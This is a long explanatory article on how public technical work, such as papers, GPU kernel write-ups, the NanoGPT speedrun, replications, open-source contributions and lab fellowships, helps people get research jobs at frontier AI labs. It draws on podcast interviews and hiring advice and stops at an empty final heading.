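# Public projects as a route to research jobs at AI labs

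## What did Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken say about getting hired?

A public project is technical work that anyone can inspect, such as a paper, a code repository, a blog post that works through a problem, or a record on a benchmark. Some researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), got their jobs partly because someone at the lab had come across their public work. Their title may be research scientist or research engineer. At several labs the two roles overlap heavily, and people in both design experiments and write the code that runs them.

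An employer filling such a role can't observe an applicant's ability before hiring them. The economist Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) is the standard treatment of this problem. In its simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and only the workers know which kind they are. Schooling adds nothing to what they produce, but an amount *y* of it costs the weaker workers *y* and the stronger ones only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The weaker workers won't get that much schooling if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. The stronger ones will if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, but only because schooling costs the weaker group more. A public project can also separate applicants if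 someone without the skill would struggle to produce it. Unlike the schooling in Spence's example, the project often resembles the job, so an employer can also learn from its contents.

In March 2024, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked two friends, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, how labs had noticed them, in the episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Douglas worked at Google DeepMind on Gemini, Google's family of models. Bricken worked at Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal parts. Each had been in the field for about a year and a half.

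### How the two of them got in

Douglas had a first degree in robotics and wanted to do graduate research in robotics and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding success), but the programmes he wanted didn't take him. He joined the consulting firm McKinsey instead and did research in his spare time, from 10pm to 2am on most nights and for at least six to eight hours on each weekend day. Taken literally, that is around forty hours of research a week.

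The projects began with robots. Then Douglas read an essay on the scaling hypothesis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern and decided that the way to solve robotics was to train much larger models on several kinds of data at once. He tried this with a grant from Google's Tensor Research Cloud, which gives outsiders time on the company's TPU chips. He had trouble scaling the training and asked about it online.

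James Bradbury, then at Google and later at Anthropic, saw the questions. Douglas told Patel that Bradbury thought he already knew everyone in the world who was asking such things. Bradbury looked at the robotics work on Douglas's blog and got in touch to suggest a chat about working at Google. Douglas's good questions caught his attention first, in a specialism small enough for a stranger to stand out, and the finished work then served as a check.

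Douglas later learned that Bradbury and a manager had hired him as an experiment in pairing a person of extremely high enthusiasm and agency with some of the best engineers Bradbury knew. He credits much of his later usefulness to the first two or three months of that mentoring. Bradbury seems to have been betting on how fast Douglas would learn, rather than treating his public work as proof that he could already do the job. When Patel asked whether Google had tried the experiment again, Douglas named a close collaborator, Enrique, who had never gone to university and whom he considers the stronger engineer. But Enrique moved over from Google's search team, so his case is evidence for mentoring people without the usual credentials and little evidence about finding them through public work.

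Bricken got his job at Anthropic through a conversation at a conference. He had entered graduate school to apply machine learning to protein design, dropped a laboratory rotation, and wrote a first-year paper that mapped the attention operation in transformers (the design behind today's language models) onto the cerebellum. He then worked on sparse networks, in which only a few units are active at once. At the conference, he joined a group of people chatting and mentioned this work. One of them was Tristan Hume of Anthropic, which was then trying to make its models' neurons fire more sparsely so that researchers could tell what each one did. Bricken shared drafts of his paper with Hume, became his resident, and then moved into a permanent post. He told Patel that he would probably have applied to Anthropic eventually, but at least a year later.

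A draft passed to one reader is hardly a public project, but in both stories a specialist saw and understood the candidate's work before any recruiter was involved. Both men also stressed luck, and Douglas described his evening research as a way to create some, much like going to conferences. Patel worried that this sort of discovery depends on people like Bradbury choosing to spend their very valuable time on strangers. Douglas largely agreed, though he said that researchers do in practice look out for interesting people.

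Douglas also said that Jeff Dean, the Google engineer who helped found Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, had told him about a cold email from Chris Olah, now a well-known interpretability researcher. It led to what Dean called one of the most important hires he ever made. Olah's own account, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), is broadly consistent with this secondhand story. Olah left university without a degree and took a Thiel Fellowship, which paid $100,000 to young people who wanted to work on their own projects. Some of the emails that mattered most to him took a week each to write. He estimates that 99% of the cold emails he receives are terrible, so a message that engages closely with a researcher's papers can easily be the best one they get that week. 80,000 Hours adds that Olah did independent research first,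 which Dean's anecdote leaves out, and that the position he eventually got at Google Brain was an internship.

*Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA*, a blogger's 2016 tally of the team, put the share with doctorates at 78% and singled out Olah as the clear outlier. He tells almost everyone who writes to him for advice that they should go to university, because few people work hard on their own projects without outside pressure. He thinks having already finished a large personal project is a pretty good test of whether someone is one of those few.

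Google Brain also had a more conventional route in, a residency programme that Douglas called astonishingly effective at finding good people without strong machine-learning backgrounds. A resident whom Google (2017) interviewed had applied in the last year of an undergraduate degree, mostly as a backup for graduate school, and then deferred graduate school for a year to take the place.

### Two criteria and two examples

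It was Patel who brought up technical blog posts. He told listeners not to picture hiring as an efficient machine that takes in applications and ranks them, and said it matters whether someone has written an interesting technical post about their research or is making interesting contributions. He then asked Douglas to expand.

Douglas answered that people look for "agency and putting yourself out there" and "the ability to do something at a world-class level". Earlier in the Patel interview, both guests had explained agency, mostly with stories from their jobs. Bricken said that when a bug in somebody else's part of the code blocks him, he fixes it or hacks around it. Douglas said he takes on problems that fall between teams and solves the whole problem himself. An unpaid project is a reasonable proxy for agency, because nobody assigned it and nobody would have complained if it had never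 been finished.

Both of Douglas's examples of "world-class" work are narrow, though the term sounds forbidding. One is a paper about a board game, and the other is a blog post about multiplying matrices.

The paper is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by Andy Jones, who by 2024 worked at Anthropic. It concerns scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the computation spent on training it. Researchers had found such laws for language and images by varying the model while keeping the task the same. Jones varied the task too, using the board game Hex, which is easy to shrink, on boards from 3×3 up to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained the models with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and learns entirely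 from games against itself.

Jones trained about 200 models, the smallest a single neuron and the largest eight layers of 1,024, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them along the way. The snapshots played one another to produce Elo ratings, the system chess uses, with perfect play fixed at zero. At each board size Jones then took the best rating reached for each amount of training computation. Between the level of random play and the level of perfect play, one formula fits all the boards:

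Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(training computation) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

Ten times the computation adds roughly 500 points to a player's rating. A player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. Each extra row on the board lowers the rating by 430 points, so perfect play needs about seven times as much computation for each added row (10^(430/510)). Jones also fitted the formula to the small boards alone and found that it predicted results on larger ones. The error fell exponentially as he included more small boards. This made the paper useful to people with large budgets, because it suggested that cheap experiments on easy problems could predict the results of expensive ones on hard problems.

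A second result came from varying how far the trained program searched during play. Each time training computation rose tenfold, the program needed about fifteen times less computation during play to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected a gain in strength to take much less computation during play than in training. He explained that a search during play has to find a good move for one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

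Jones's experiments needed little computing power. Training took about 500 hours on rented RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are graphics cards made for gamers, and the evaluation matches took about 100 more on two cards he owned. Small boards need only small networks, and half a million parameters were enough for perfect play on a 9×9 board, against roughly 20 million in one open copy of AlphaZero for Go. With networks that small, the rest of the program becomes the bottleneck, so Jones wrote the rules of Hex and the move search to run on the graphics card itself, with some 32,000 games going at once. These details support Douglas's description of the paper, that it needed few resources and showed both engineering skill and a grasp of the most topical problem of the time. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counts the paper among the earliest examples of such scaling in reinforcement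 learning and reports that later work found similar behaviour in Connect Four and Pentago.

As Douglas understood it, Anthropic and OpenAI both badly wanted to hire Jones basically as soon as the paper came out. That account is second-hand, and the people doing the hiring already knew Jones. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and credits him with suggesting the training-versus-play experiment. He also thanks Jan Leike and Jacob Hilton, then both at OpenAI, for their advice. The paper may well have settled the matter, but some of its readers had already seen part of the work in progress.

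Douglas's other example was Simon Boehm, who had joined Anthropic's performance team and had written what Douglas considers the reference on optimising "a CUDA map model" (a mistranscription of "matmul", short for matrix multiplication) on a GPU. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips, and matrix multiplication makes up almost all the arithmetic in training and running large models. In *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), Boehm speeds up a kernel (a small program that runs one operation on the chip) from about 1% to about 94% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library.

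Boehm first calculates how fast the chip should be able to multiply two matrices of 4,092 rows and columns. The 137 billion operations would take 4.5 milliseconds at the advertised speed, and moving the necessary data would take only about a third of a millisecond, so arithmetic should be the limit. But the simplest kernel takes half a second, about a hundred times longer than calculated, because its threads (the chip's parallel workers) spend most of that time waiting for data. Nearly every later step reduces this waiting.

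| Step | What changes | Billions of operations per second | Share of cuBLAS speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive kernel | Each thread computes one entry of the result | 309 | 1.3% |
| Coalesced reads | Neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so the chip merges their requests | 1,987 | 8.5% |
| Shared memory | Threads copy blocks of both matrices into fast memory on the chip | 2,980 | 12.8% |
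| One-dimensional tiling | Each thread computes 8 entries | 8,475 | 36.5% |
| Two-dimensional tiling | Each thread computes an 8×8 square of entries | 15,972 | 68.7% |
| Vectorised access | Threads move 128 bits at a time instead of 32 | 18,237 | 78.4% |
| Autotuning | A script tries about 400 combinations of tile sizes | 19,721 | 84.8% |
| Warp tiling | Another layer of tiles matches the groups of 32 threads that the chip schedules together | 21,779 | 93.7% |

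The two tiling steps account for more than half of the final speed. A thread that computes a square of results can use each number it loads several times. If *K* is the length of the row and column that go into one result, reads from shared memory fall from 2*K* per result to 9*K*/8 with the first step and *K*/4 with the second.

The first 80% took Boehm two weekends and the rest took four more. The worklog includes what went wrong, such as two kernels that came out slower overall and a reordering trick that didn't help, and Boehm admits to not knowing why the best tile sizes work best. These details are probably more useful than the 94% figure to someone deciding whether to interview Boehm, because they show how Boehm diagnoses a slow program. The 94% applies to large matrices at 32-bit precision. On small ones the kernel does poorly against cuBLAS, which picks from hundreds of specialised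 versions.

The kernel's speed was soon out of date. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a sequel by another engineer, reports that the same algorithm reaches only 4% of cuBLAS speed on Nvidia's newer H100 chip, while that engineer's own kernel reaches 107%. The explanation of the original kernel has held up much better, and *mxfp8 gemm* (2026), a post on kernels for a later generation of chips, still refers readers to it for background.

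Douglas said that work like Boehm's worklog would, in his mind, make a lab want to interview or hire its author immediately. He never said that the worklog got Boehm the job. The surviving copy ends with an invitation to work with Boehm at Anthropic, on a team led by Tristan Hume, who had met Bricken at a conference, so Boehm already worked there when those lines were added. The example is good evidence of what impresses Douglas but weak evidence of how Boehm was hired.

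### The limits they put on it

Bricken told Patel that he still had to go through the whole hiring process, with all the standard interviews, and Douglas added that everyone does. Patel thought this was stupid, because if a researcher with excellent taste wants somebody, the lab should trust that taste. Douglas defended the interviews as a way to remove bias, and said that a well-designed one should pick out the same strong candidates anyway.

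Bricken gave a more practical reason, which was that some people seem really great and then turn out to be unable to code. He didn't say whether such people had public work, but they could have, since a paper has co-authors and a repository may contain a lot of other people's code. He also said that interviews provide limited signal and that Anthropic takes references really seriously. On this account, a public project gets a candidate into the process, and the result then depends heavily on other evidence.

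Neither Douglas nor Bricken gave any numbers. Every story in the interview is about someone who got the job, and nobody in it could know how many people spent their nights on equally good projects that nobody like Bradbury saw. Patel came close to this point when he said that people attribute their own careers to chance but treat everyone else's as inevitable.

Douglas suggested that listeners apply the methods of Bricken's team to Mixtral, an open model built from sub-networks called experts, to find out whether each expert specialises in a recognisable subject. Mixtral's developers had reported no clear specialisation, but Douglas suspected that it was there.

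### What they added in 2025

By the spring of 2025 Douglas had joined Bricken at Anthropic, and the two made further appearances on the podcast. In the first, *AMA*, Patel asked whether people could still get discovered by finding an open issue on the code-sharing site GitHub and trying to solve it. Douglas replied that this was still what they looked for in hiring. He also called blogging "definitely underrated", because good technical writing almost always gets passed around, but said his and Bricken's own blogs were only "somewhat relevant" to their getting hired.

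Bricken put more weight on organised programmes than he had in 2024. He praised MATS, which pays people to do AI safety research under a mentor, and the similar Anthropic Fellows Program, and said that Anthropic and other labs had hired several people from them. He told Patel that these programmes at first served people who lacked the money or time to make a name for themselves. This is a real change to the earlier advice, because few people can do forty hours a week of unpaid research, and Bricken himself had credited a safety net for his willingness to take risks.

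Later that spring, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel asked for an open problem that would impress a lab. Douglas cited Jones again. He said reinforcement learning had become central to training language models, so papers extending the board-game results were again worth writing, as were tests of whether such training teaches a model anything new or only brings out answers it could already reach in enough attempts. Bricken suggested comparing the internals of two versions of a model, for instance to see what changes when someone tricks one into ignoring its safety training. He also told listeners they didn't need permission to start and could simply apply to Anthropic.

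Douglas's firmest promise was about the kind of work Boehm does. He thought anyone who built an extremely efficient transformer implementation, in CUDA or on Google's or Amazon's chips, would have a pretty high likelihood of a job offer. This went further than his 2024 comment about wanting to "interview/hire" such a person. His reason was that labs can trust relatively few people to own a model's performance from end to end. He was also recruiting for his employer at the time, and when Bricken urged listeners to apply, Patel teased him about getting his equity up.

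## How do replications, open-source code and writing lead to jobs, including on safety teams?

### Improving published work

Before Douglas told listeners to extend Jones's board-game paper, Keller Jordan had done the same with a different paper. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described Jordan's path to the company in a January 2026 thread. Jordan brought a Google researcher an improvement to a recent paper, and the researcher mentored him until they published a paper together at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Jordan then started a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun.

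The ICLR paper was *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), with Google's Behnam Neyshabur as last author. It starts from a puzzle about averaging two neural networks. Separately trained networks may learn similar features but store them in differently ordered neurons, so averaging their weights produces a network that barely works. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the average would perform about as well as the originals if someone first reordered one network's neurons to match the other's. In deep networks of ordinary width, however, the average still performed clearly worse than the originals after reordering.

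Jordan and his co-authors found a reason. Matched neurons agree only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.4, so the average of two neurons varies less than either one does:

variance of the average ≈ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) × original variance = 0.7 × original variance

The loss compounds from layer to layer, until the last layers give almost the same output for every input. The fix is to rescale each neuron so its mean and spread match those in the original networks. For one pair of large image classifiers, this cut the penalty for averaging from 76% to 20%.

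Someone who worked on the original problem is best placed to judge a contribution like this, and Entezari became a co-author. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a stranger who proposes a good extension of a paper can get his attention, and that he'll help if he has time. But somebody has to read the message, and Jordan had some help with that. According to a footnote in the paper, the collaboration was facilitated by ML Collective, a non-profit that supports people doing research outside the usual institutions. A joint paper also makes it hard for outsiders to tell who did what.

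### The NanoGPT speedrun

Jordan created the speedrun's code repository in June 2024. According to its documentation, reproduced in *Modded-NanoGPT* on the software index ecosyste.ms, contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a held-out part of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one). At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 27 (e^−3.28). Contestants can change almost everything except the stream of text. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of OpenAI's small GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By February 2025, contestants needed about 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens.

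A single attempt is cheap. Karpathy put three hours on a machine with eight H100s at about $73 in a January 2026 note that Willison (2026) reposted. At that rate, a 3-minute run costs about $1.20 and the original 45-minute run about $18, before setup and several minutes of compilation. Trying ideas that fail costs more. A Yale student describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) how a team of three set a record of 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, on chips provided through their course.

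Nearly every record comes with a log that includes the code, so anybody with the hardware can rerun it. A single run could meet the target loss by luck, so the rules require enough runs to show (p < 0.01) that the average loss meets it. An employer doesn't have to take the contestant's word for the result, which is unusual for something on a CV.

| Date | Time before | Time after | What changed |
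|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 min | 31.4 min | Jordan tuned the learning rate and changed how the model encodes word positions |
| October 2024 | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced a new training method, Muon |
| October 2024 | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | Jordan installed a newer version of the PyTorch library |
| November 2024 | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | A contestant replaced the attention code with a version that handles much longer stretches of text |
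| January 2025 | 3.57 min | 3.4 min | A contestant halved a cap on the model's output scores |
| February 2026 | 96.8 s | 95.2 s | An AI system, Aster, refined the kernels |
| May 2026 | 81.8 s | 81.2 s | The Yale team added an adjustable gate to the attention layers |

The time saved is a poor measure of skill. Installing a newer library cut the record time by 8%. The Yale team's idea, which came months later and took much more work, cut it by less than 1%, because earlier contestants had already found the big savings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorts the records by depth and by where each idea came from. It classes the library upgrade and the halved cap as shallow, and Muon as an invention of the speedrun. Anyone hiring from the record table would need to make similar distinctions.

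Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that decides how to adjust the weights at each step. For each matrix of weights, it starts with an adjustment *G* based on recent steps. *G* can be factored as *USV*ᵀ, where *S* holds the sizes of the adjustment in different directions. Muon replaces *G* with roughly *UV*ᵀ, which makes those sizes nearly equal, so that a few directions no longer dominate. Calculating *UV*ᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon applies a polynomial five times to bring the sizes to between about 0.7 and 1.1. According to the documentation, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same data, with less than 2% extra running time. Muon is the contest's best-known invention, but Jordan traces parts of it to his earlier speedruns on image classification and to a draft that Bernstein sent him.

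Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't work on larger models. But he scaled the October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it matched the larger GPT-2 on a standard test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. *Aster* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger open model, have since trained it with Muon. Karpathy has said that many recent improvements to nanochat, his own small training project, came from the speedrun.

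The contest also gives participants an audience. In his documentation, Jordan invites record-setters to post their results and "vacuum up all the clout" for themselves, and promises to repost them. This partly addresses Patel's worry that unknown people depend on a busy researcher happening to notice them.

Jordan had published papers before he joined OpenAI, though one version of his story in the press says he got in with no papers and a single blog post, his write-up of Muon. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists *REPAIR* at ICLR in 2023, a paper with Jordan as sole author at ICLR in 2024, and a workshop paper later that year. Both ICLR papers came before the speedrun. The post may have been what people at OpenAI were talking about when they hired him, but anyone could already test the method it described, and Jordan had been publishing for two years when he wrote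 it.

### Replication

Replication means rebuilding a published experiment to see whether it gives the same result. In the late 2010s it was common advice for software engineers who wanted to join a safety team, a group inside or outside a lab that works on making AI systems safe. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI discussed the route on a podcast in 2018, and 80,000 Hours turned it into a guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). The guide advised readers to pick a subfield that a lab cared about, read a few dozen of its main papers, and reimplement a few of the algorithms those papers relied on. It estimated that this would take 200 hours or more of focused work for people who could already pass a Google software engineering interview. It told them not to worry about new ideas, or even about safety, at this stage.

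The guide's case study was Ziegler, who in January 2018 was a strong programmer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn. He and a housemate then spent about six weeks on deep reinforcement learning. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about two hours on each including discussion, and spent 2 to 10 days on each algorithm. They kept fixing bugs in their version of one algorithm, PPO, until it came close to OpenAI's. Ziegler then interviewed and joined the safety team as an engineer.

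This is good evidence that reimplementing algorithms can prepare someone for an interview. It is weaker evidence that public projects lead to jobs, since the guide doesn't mention anyone at OpenAI looking at Ziegler's code, and he had spoken to the head of the team before he started. According to 80,000 Hours' introduction to the podcast, he had also left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, so he already had a background in the field. Olsson later moved to Anthropic.

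The guide pointed readers to a more sobering account, Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Rahtz rebuilt a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind in which an agent learned from human judgements of its behaviour. He expected the project to take three months of his spare time, an estimate he thought was pessimistic, but it took eight. He also spent about $850 on rented computing, in addition to using his university's machines for free.

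Rahtz spent most of the project debugging. Getting the program to work even in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it. One fault, in how the program scaled rewards and pixel values, took a couple of months to find because the obvious measurements looked fine. Near the end, Rahtz reran a job that had worked and found the same settings succeeded only one time in three. When each test takes ten hours, a programmer can't try every idea. Rahtz became much more productive once he spent longer thinking between runs and kept a detailed log of his hypotheses.

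Rahtz had wanted to become a better researcher, but he thought his research ability had hardly improved, while his engineering had improved a lot. Reproducing a paper gave him no practice at choosing a question. He suggested that people who want both skills extend an interesting paper that has clean code, which is close to what Jordan later did.

By 2022 Rahtz was at DeepMind and was first author of *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Its method lets an agent learn about dangers in a simulator built from people's careful exploration, and it cut unsafe behaviour during training by a factor of 3 to 20. Two of his co-authors, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, had also worked on the paper he reproduced in 2018. The replication was obviously relevant to the DeepMind job, but Rahtz wrote his account before he had that job, so the account can't show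 that the replication got him hired.

Aryaman Arora, a PhD student at Stanford who also works part-time at the research organisation Transluce, makes a more recent and far smaller request of students who want to do interpretability research with him. In *Recruiting*, he asks them to send a notebook, ideally of fewer than ten blocks of code, that reproduces one result from an existing paper. They can use a small model such as GPT-2, report negative results and have a language model help with the code, because Arora is more interested in what they chose to investigate. Eight months of debugging wouldn't help an applicant here, since the test is mainly of choosing what to investigate, the skill Rahtz felt he hadn't practised. Successful applicants get unpaid supervision and perhaps a conference paper, but they are still some way from a job.

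### Open-source code

Andy Jones, who wrote the board-game paper, published a recruiting post in 2021 after joining Anthropic. He told engineers that the big safety labs wanted to interview anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library that day. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code project, which its maintainers review before accepting. Jones had in mind a new feature or a fix for a serious bug that took a few weeks' work.

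Jones's reason was that getting a change into PyTorch resembled the job. Experiments on large models ran on hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and someone who could get a change into PyTorch could probably get one into Anthropic's code. Compared with a replication, an accepted change also shows that a person can work in a large codebase that other people wrote and satisfy reviewers who have no reason to be lenient. But Jones asked only whether engineers could write such a change and never said they had to have done it, so his post is often a better argument for applying than for spending months on open-source work first.

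The second half of the test, giving some nuanced thoughts on AI and the future, drew the sharpest objection. One commenter called it an extremely counterproductive interview question, because it would favour people who speak impressively and candidates could now rehearse an answer. The commenter argued that companies with better hiring methods would already have turned away many of the good talkers who couldn't code, so those people would be overrepresented among Anthropic's applicants. Jones replied that the test was only for engineers to apply to themselves, and he declined to discuss Anthropic's actual interviews.

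Other readers had doubts about the pull request itself. One pointed out that a useful change requires detailed knowledge of a library's shortcomings, which an excellent engineer might never have needed, and suggested publishing a difficult practice problem instead. Another found "great engineer" too vague. Jones said the vagueness was deliberate because he and others had tried to define great engineering precisely and missed the point.

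Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, favoured public code more strongly than Jones did. When a bioinformatics engineer in China with poor university grades asked online how to get into AI, the person running Conjecture's hiring round encouraged him to apply. The recruiter said the company didn't care massively about credentials and gave much more weight to interesting open-source projects. An early Conjecture employee without a degree described getting in after building an interface for GPT-3 and contributing to EleutherAI, an open research group. In the same discussion, though, someone who interviewed data scientists warned that an impressive project wouldn't save a candidate who did badly on the routine parts of an interview.

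The engineer shortage behind Jones's post probably no longer exists in the general form he described. Even then, the shortage was of exceptional engineers, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had about 500 applicants for 30 places on a training course. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to its guide that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018. More recent evidence is about specialists. Douglas's 2025 remarks were about performance engineers, and Latent Space's May 2026 newsletter *How to land a job at a frontier lab (on Pretraining)* highlights kernel work as an important part of Vlad Feinberg's advice to applicants. None of these sources counts vacancies or candidates, but they give a general software engineer little reason to expect an interview on the strength of one pull request.

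A long list of small contributions doesn't help much either. Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* warns early-career researchers against contributing to many projects before they have shown depth in one.

### Technical writing

In a 2025 guide to getting into mechanistic interpretability, Nanda called public research output the best credential for a job, a PhD place or informal mentoring. He has only an undergraduate degree and admits to being biased about PhDs.

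Nanda's argument is close to Spence's: hiring managers know little about applicants, so they need evidence that is hard to fake, such as good public research. Nanda also says that productivity and conscientiousness matter enormously in a researcher but are very hard to test in an interview, whereas a record of finished work gives some evidence of both. If the record is good enough, he thinks interviewers may do little more than look for red flags and confirm that the person can write code and run experiments. But Bricken says he still had to do all the standard interviews at Anthropic, which suggests that applicants shouldn't count on this.

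Nanda recommends that beginners spend up to a month learning the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before starting projects worth writing up. A blog post is fine to start with, but he thinks turning a good post into a preprint, a paper put online without peer review, takes little extra effort and makes the work easier for others to recognise as research. Workshops have a much lower bar for papers than the main conferences. Conference acceptance is a useful but noisy credential, and interpretability researchers care less about peer review than most of the field.

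The write-up should make one to three claims and give the evidence for each, because readers won't remember more. Nanda prefers a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result to a poorly supported positive one, and says he often thinks well of people who publish the former. He reasons that most research is wrong by default, and suspects this includes at least one paper he had co-authored in the previous year or two. A candidate who honestly reports a failure shows some ability to catch their own mistakes, which is otherwise hard for a hiring manager to see.

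Nanda applies similar standards to cold emails. On the podcast, he said that he is more interested in whether someone has contributed a lot to a meaningful open-source library, or helped with a paper in some specific way, than in whether they belong to a particular lab. The host added that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, of whom about seven were at frontier AI companies. Others had gone into government or may still have been studying, so the rest shouldn't be counted as failures. But all 50 had Nanda as a mentor, and most people publishing alone don't have that kind of help.

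His advice also suits his own field best. Interpretability needs little computing power and gives quick feedback, so one person with a small model can find something new. Nanda warns that most industry labs require significantly stronger engineering skills than independent research does, because their staff work in a large codebase with hundreds of other people. A good post about a small model won't show that someone can work in that setting.

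### Fellowships that pay for public work

Some programmes now pay people while they build the record that Nanda describes. The Anthropic Fellows Program, where Bricken is a possible mentor, lasts four months. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in the United States, or roughly $65,000 in all, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows work mostly with open models and public interfaces, and aim to produce a public output such as a paper.

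Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers and over 40% received full-time offers from the company. The second figure is the best published number on any of these routes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the papers. Anthropic had also selected the fellows from a larger pool and watched them work for four months, and it hasn't said how many it would have hired without the papers.

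Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have previous experience, and it lists a record of open-source contributions only as something strong candidates may have. Applicants still go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They also need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

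## How much does public work count beside degrees, referrals, contests and interviews?

### What the labs ask for

Anthropic gives applicants much the same advice that Nanda gives newcomers to interpretability. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells them to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé. It also says that about half its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous machine-learning experience, and many employees never went to college.

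These figures describe the people Anthropic hired, so they can't show whether a PhD helps an applicant. If one applicant in ten has a PhD, those who do are nine times as likely to be hired as those who don't. If half have one, the two groups are equally likely to be hired, and if four in five do, applicants with PhDs are only a quarter as likely to be hired as the rest. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its applicants have PhDs. Even a ninefold advantage might come from what people learn during a PhD rather than from the degree itself. The half with PhDs and the half with earlier machine-learning experience may also overlap, though a physicist with a doctorate may never have trained a model. Anything from none to half of the technical staff could have neither. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of its hires had public work.

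On the same page, Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers. It says they'll do better in the interviews and have as much say in the company's direction, and that engineers are often first authors on its papers.

OpenAI gave contests more weight than independent projects when it recruited a small group of undergraduates and recent graduates in March 2026. Its advert, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, offered $295,000 a year for a full-time research post that began with a month of training. OpenAI strongly encouraged applications from people who had done well in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Putnam (a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates), the ICPC (a programming contest for university teams) or similar competitions. It also welcomed top performers in its own challenges, which include Parameter Golf. The advert required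 exceptional mathematical or algorithmic problem-solving and listed independent projects among the preferred qualifications.

OpenAI's stated reason was that many of its strongest researchers had first distinguished themselves in such competitions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that recruits from contests will find contest winners among its best people, and probably also among its weaker ones, whom companies don't mention in adverts. The emphasis on contests also seems particular to this cohort. *Residency 2026*, an advert for another OpenAI programme, lists competition awards, projects, publications and open-source contributions side by side.

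Vlad Feinberg leads pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training a model) at Google DeepMind, according to The Peterman Pod's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*. In his May 2026 advice to applicants, he says that well-connected students from strong programmes fill many of the places, and that exercises don't replace five to ten years of signalling. Someone who won medals at school, went to a famous university and published with a famous supervisor may well have been signalling for that long. But Feinberg thinks a widely adopted public repository still creates opportunities.

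Referrals are hard to separate from public work, because public work is one way for a stranger to get a referral. Bradbury read Douglas's blog and then became his contact inside Google, so Douglas could count as a hire through either route. The students Feinberg describes can often get that kind of introduction from a supervisor.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, hires for Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes open models. He recently helped hire two people who came in through what he calls side doors rather than the careers page. He knew one from their blog posts and online reputation. The other sent him an excellent cold email with posts on subjects he was working on, and had already made meaningful contributions to open-source language-model software. Lambert thinks a single excellent post can show real and rare understanding. He advises showing depth before breadth, and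 counts it slightly against junior researchers if they are middle authors on too many papers. He says some companies hire heavily from Twitter and others from communities such as the NanoGPT speedrun.

Ai2 isn't a frontier lab, and it may value a public record more than frontier labs do because it works in the open. Lambert says that people in closed labs can almost never make their work visible, so they have to rely on responsibility and execution. When one closed lab recruits from another, it presumably can't read much of the candidate's recent work and has to ask people who know it. For senior jobs, references therefore probably count for more than anything a candidate has published recently.

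Lambert sees little reason for PhD students to finish their degrees if they have an offer to do modelling research at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's Gemini team, unless they want to become professors. But for two posts on his own team, he would ideally hire people with a PhD or a similar number of years in technology. He seems to care more about the years of experience than the degree itself.

### The applicants nobody hears about

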